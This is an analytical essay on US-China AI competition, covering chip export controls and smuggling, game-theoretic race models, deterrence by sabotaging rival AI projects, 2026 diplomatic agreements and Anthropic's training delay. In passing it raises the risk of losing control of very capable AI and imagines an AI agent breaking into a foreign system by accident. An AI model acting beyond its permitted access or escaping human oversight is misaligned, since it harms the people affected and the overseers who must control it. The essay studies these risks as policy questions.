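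Forecasts that China's chipmaking capacity will grow quickly are compatible with forecasts that Huawei will produce far less AI compute than Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory and China makes very little of it. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, the share could stay around 1% through 2028. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's. This is fairly good evidence that the controls on memory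 and equipment limit Chinese production, though it can't show how well Huawei would have done without them.

### How restricted chips reach China

According to data from Nanos and colleagues, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by power draw, ended up in China. The public part of their evidence comes from customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figure. Many of these servers are ordinary, but those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they contain AI chips.

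The trade statistics account for at least $11 billion of chips in 2026. Grunewald describes a case in which $2.5 billion of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, $11 billion corresponds to a little under half a gigawatt. The public data therefore make large-scale smuggling very plausible, but most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate rests on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells access to its data.

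Other estimates of smuggling are also large and uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that compute equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is about as fast as the H200. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) traced purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

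Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The two are hard to tell apart, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

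### If algorithms matter more than hardware

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Export controls are unlikely to stop China from training any strong model. At 40% of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is twenty times that amount. China also needs fewer chips over time to reach a given capability, as long as its researchers discover or copy better algorithms.

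Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the time that a hardware lead is worth. Suppose better chips and algorithms together multiply the leader's effective compute by G each year, and a rival with the same algorithms has R times less hardware. The rival is then behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If G is 10, a sixfold hardware gap amounts to a lag of about nine months, and doubling the gap adds three and a half months. If G is 30, the same gap amounts to a lag of about six months, and doubling it adds two and a half months. The calculation is crude, but it helps explain why a country far behind in chips can be only months behind in models.

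Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a lab with six times the compute and equal labour progresses about 2.2 times as fast. The advantage should be greater when AI does much of the research, because AI labour also runs on chips.

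Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times in one of 10²⁵. A rival that copies such a method but has only small clusters gains little from it. Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters more as companies deploy models in large teams. Hardware controls are therefore better suited to limiting how much AI China can use, and how fast its AI improves, than to preventing it from gaining any particular capability.

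### The arguments over tighter controls

Anthropic and many security hawks want much tighter controls. As Rhodium describes their case, AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so the US has only a short time to use its lead in compute, and it could risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slowed down too. The best reply is that this case assumes a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI research speeds up gradually instead, a few extra months of lead may not justify the lost sales and Chinese retaliation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

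Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell more chips to China. He argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology and that bans push it towards its own. Nvidia also has a clear financial interest, since TechInsights put Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 to $50 billion if supply were unlimited. A ban would cost Nvidia less than that, because supply is short and it can sell many of the same chips to other customers. A firmer number is the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took in early 2025 on unsold H20s and orders for parts after the US government stopped H20 sales to China.

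The weak point in the case for selling is that dependence is useful only if it lasts. China can keep using an H200 after relations break down, so each sale leaves it better able to manage if American supply stops. Renting avoids this, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. Washington now licenses some sales to China while restricting rentals abroad, which is odd if the aim is leverage. Large American cloud companies would profit from the alternative in Rhodium's first scenario, which may make it politically attractive. Beijing may not cooperate, since it is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry.

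Some direct evidence suggests that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse what companies told investors, and found that Chinese firms responded to the semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development. Chinese chipmakers also gain customers who can't buy from Nvidia. But more research spending doesn't necessarily increase output, and China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022. Controls on equipment and memory also make each yuan of that spending less productive.

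Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the claim. Suppose strict enforcement guaranteed fast growth in Chinese output and the rental policy guaranteed slow growth. Even on this extreme assumption, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would give the US a larger lead before then. The claim is much stronger for the 2030s, when a large Chinese chip industry could keep growing and supply other countries too.

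### Rare earths, allies and third countries

China can also threaten to restrict exports. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machinery. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules that would have applied even to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign products made with American technology. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new rules for a year. The US in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies owned by those on its lists (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

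The model of outside options fits this episode well. The United States had few other sources of refined rare earths, so it made a concession to keep its supply. It can respond as China has to the chip controls, by subsidizing production that would otherwise be unprofitable. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, with little loss of trade overall. Until the United States has other suppliers, the fear of retaliation will probably limit how far Washington goes with export controls. Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between its two scenarios may be the most likely.

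The US can't run the chip controls alone either. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors, and South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory. If even one of these suppliers sold freely to China, the loss of control could be much larger than its market share suggests, as in the square-root example. Clayton and colleagues argue that a powerful country can benefit from credibly limiting its own demands, because its partners then have less reason to build alternatives. Frequent policy changes make it difficult to commit credibly to such limits. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment, and four months later it imposed new licence requirements on five other countries.

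The rivalry between the United States and China is now also harming those five countries. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold.

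The exemption for American companies puts local ones at a further disadvantage. A Malaysian operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import by filing reports, so more of the profit from Malaysian data centres is likely to go abroad. A Brazilian university that wants its own advanced servers has to wait for a licence or rent from an American company, which leaves it dependent in the way Hirschman described. The new licence requirements give these customers a reason to want an alternative, though Huawei makes too few chips to offer much of one yet.

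## Must competition between states become a race, and could agreements restrain it?

Competition between states doesn't have to become a race. If governments fear a shared disaster enough, each would rather be cautious as long as its rivals are too. But each government then needs a way to know that its rivals are being cautious, which the agreements of 2026 don't yet provide.

### Why speed can pay even when everyone loses

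Racing creates what economists call an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. Suppose a country can raise its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 50% to 60% by skipping safety tests, but doing so adds a 3% risk of a disaster in which ten countries, including itself and its rival, would each lose 100. On average the country gains 10 from the better odds and loses 3 from the added risk, so it skips the tests. Its rival's chance of winning falls by the same amount, which cancels the gain of 10, and the added risk leaves the ten countries together 30 worse off on average.

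The same problem appears in a game between two states that each choose to be cautious or fast. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, choosing speed raises a state's payoff by 1, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore choose speed and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had.

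Suppose that racing alone brings a 10% chance of a disaster worth −11. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11 = 2.5. A state now does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but still does better to race if its rival races. The disaster would presumably lower the payoffs of 1 and 2 as well, but the result holds if it lowers them about equally. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models choose in such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

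In the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival being cautious. Caution is better if

$$3p + 1(1-p) > 2.5p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A government that puts the probability at 60% will therefore race, even though it would prefer mutual caution and its rival may too.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone cannot prevent a race, because a state prefers to race even when it knows its rival is cautious. Deterring it requires a penalty worth more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors catch only half of the cheats. In the stag hunt, no penalty is necessary, but each side needs enough evidence of the other's caution to raise p above two thirds.

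Retaliation can serve as the penalty if the game repeats. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 for one year, but if its rival then races forever, the cheating state gets 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Cheating therefore leaves any government that cares much about the future worse off, unless a single year's lead settles the contest for good.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for more than two competitors and for degrees of caution. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

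A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

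$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or when they dislike each other more, and higher when capability matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
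|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure μ or e for real countries, so these figures aren't forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more useful. Less enmity always reduces the risk, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study promises to share the gains. More teams usually increase the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In this case, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

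When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. Chip controls could therefore give the United States more room to be careful by enlarging its lead, but controls that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave safety unchanged.

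The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, which seems to conflict with the need for verification in the stag hunt. However, the teams in this model can't make agreements, and they learn about capability rather than caution. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who examines a rival's safety tests will also learn how good its models are. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

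Later models change who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop faster, but any setback harms only them. Suppose such a team is sure to beat one careful rival unless it has a setback. If it were careful too, it would win half the time, so, leaving aside smaller gains and losses, ignoring safety is worthwhile only if the risk of a setback is below 50%. Some AI risks do fall on the developer alone, such as a product launch that ruins a company's reputation, but losing control of a very capable system would harm others too.

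*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. In the two-state game, this could happen if racing together were so dangerous that its payoff fell from 2 to below 1. Caution would then be each state's best choice whatever its rival did, so neither would need to trust the other. But governments would have to believe the danger was that large and consider it worse than losing the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

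### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

In most technologies, a rival six months behind is a nuisance but doesn't threaten a nation's survival. The argument for treating AI differently is that AI can speed up AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating this research. By September, OpenAI valued its research agents' monthly usage at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, according to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute described in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

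Suppose a leader's effective research capacity grows threefold in the first six months, ninefold in the next six and 81-fold in the six after that. A rival on the same path, six months later, is behind by a factor of 3 at the end of the first period, 9 at the end of the second and 81 at the end of the third. The gap in capacity widens even though the rival is always six months behind. If the leader's capacity had kept tripling every six months, the factor would have stayed at 3.

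Even an 81-fold advantage in research is decisive only if the leader can turn it, within six months, into something that stops the rival from catching up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a good objection to treating every month of lead as vital, but it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage in software alone, for example in cyber attack, which doesn't require building factories first.

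Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

That argument is weaker if China isn't racing for the same goal. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely its economy should use AI, not for reaching superintelligence. But the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has named human-level general AI as the company's aim. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the November 2026 talks in Shenzhen, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while President Trump warned that regulation could hamper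 innovation. Xi's words are weak evidence of China's intentions, because the country that is behind has the most to gain if the country ahead slows down.

American policy may also affect whether competition becomes a race. A Chinese government content to spread existing AI through its factories could change its mind if it believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

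If a lead in AI could be decisive, the country that is behind has a reason to act before it's too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this theory, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. The means range from espionage and cyber attacks to strikes on nearby power plants.

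In the prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage would act as a penalty for racing. If successful sabotage cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1, racing alone would have a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint once sabotage had more than a one in three chance of success.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage would have to come before a project succeeds, and nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes intolerable. If one project in twenty were a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies detected 90% of the real bids but also raised the alarm over 5% of harmless projects, about half of all alarms would be false.

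The other essay, *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, compares this regime to a hot war. It objects that Hendrycks and colleagues accept the regime as the default while dismissing a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage will exist anyway and the task is to make them stable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on years of running a role-playing game about an AI race called Intelligence Rising, offers some support for this prediction. The facilitators often saw strong safety efforts fail at the end of the game because states that were behind started a conflict. But players in a game risk nothing by starting a war, and even if real states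 would threaten sabotage, the threats might not keep the peace.

Better AI would make cyber sabotage cheaper, but the leader could also use its newest model to defend its own data centres, so the threat might be weakest just when the leader is furthest ahead. The rival might then turn to missiles. It is also hard to tell who carried out a cyber attack. In November 2026 the British government suspected that AI tools had enabled an attack on its work and pensions ministry, but it still had to investigate the cause. In a crisis, a government might have only hours to decide whether the attacker was a criminal group or a rival state.

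Allies that host American data centres would become targets with no say over how fast American companies proceed. Some of them might want limits on the race more than either superpower does. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could lower the barriers for hackers and for people who want to make dangerous viruses. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains when such groups get stronger, so the two governments could cooperate on this more easily than on the race itself.

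### What governments and Anthropic did in 2026

| Step | What the parties agreed or announced | What is binding | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China summit, September | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | No published duty to report anything, and no penalties | Whether meetings happen, but not whether a side has kept quiet about an incident |
| Shenzhen talks, November | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions made with AI | No published terms for carrying it out | Almost nothing |
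| Manchester Compact, November | A British proposal for the G20, the group of large economies, which nobody else has yet agreed to | Nothing yet | Depends on standards still to come |
| Anthropic's delay, November | A pause of at least six weeks before training its next model | Nothing, since the company can reverse its own decision | Little without access to its computers |

The September promise is one of eight outcomes the two countries announced (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). It isn't clear which incidents would count or what notice each side would give (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Even so, a channel could be valuable. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system by accident, Washington could explain before Beijing took it for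 an attack. That makes war by mistake less likely without slowing AI development in either country. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account to CNBC afterwards, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that "major military actions" should never be autonomous, but these two descriptions don't quite match. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because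 the same drone can wait for a human's approval or attack without it, depending on its software.

Bessent also insisted that competition would continue and called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls that week.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

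Inspectors could check some of this, such as whether a company reports incidents and admits outside experts, but they couldn't certify that an AI does what people want. The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham says there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Without them, the compact would mostly bind countries that aren't in the race.

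### Slowing down alone

Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy the model. He calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

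The delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it does little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, and its competitors continue their work.

Amodei also wants all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these numbers into the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which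 is only slightly worse. Both are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 50 km/h instead of 90. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

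A pause by one party can still matter as a signal. In the stag hunt, a delay that sets a country back is better evidence of caution than a statement, and it could raise the rival's estimate of p. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In the prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up, but Lifland's plan limits that loss because the United States would restart once it saw that China was racing.

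### What inspectors would have to count

Chips are the most obvious thing to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of power. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without inspection. The difference between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China would be enough for about 40 runs of that size at once, each lasting three months. Inspectors would therefore need declared chip stocks and access to data centres rather than estimates from trade statistics.

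The limit would also have to fall over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, in two years a run of about 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ now, and inspectors would have to check far more data centres.

A waiting period like Amodei's is even harder to check, because a breach would leave traces only in a company's internal records. Inspectors might have to read logs of which models its researchers used, and those logs would contain the company's most valuable secrets. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. That work could begin before the two governments trust each other enough to agree to a limit.
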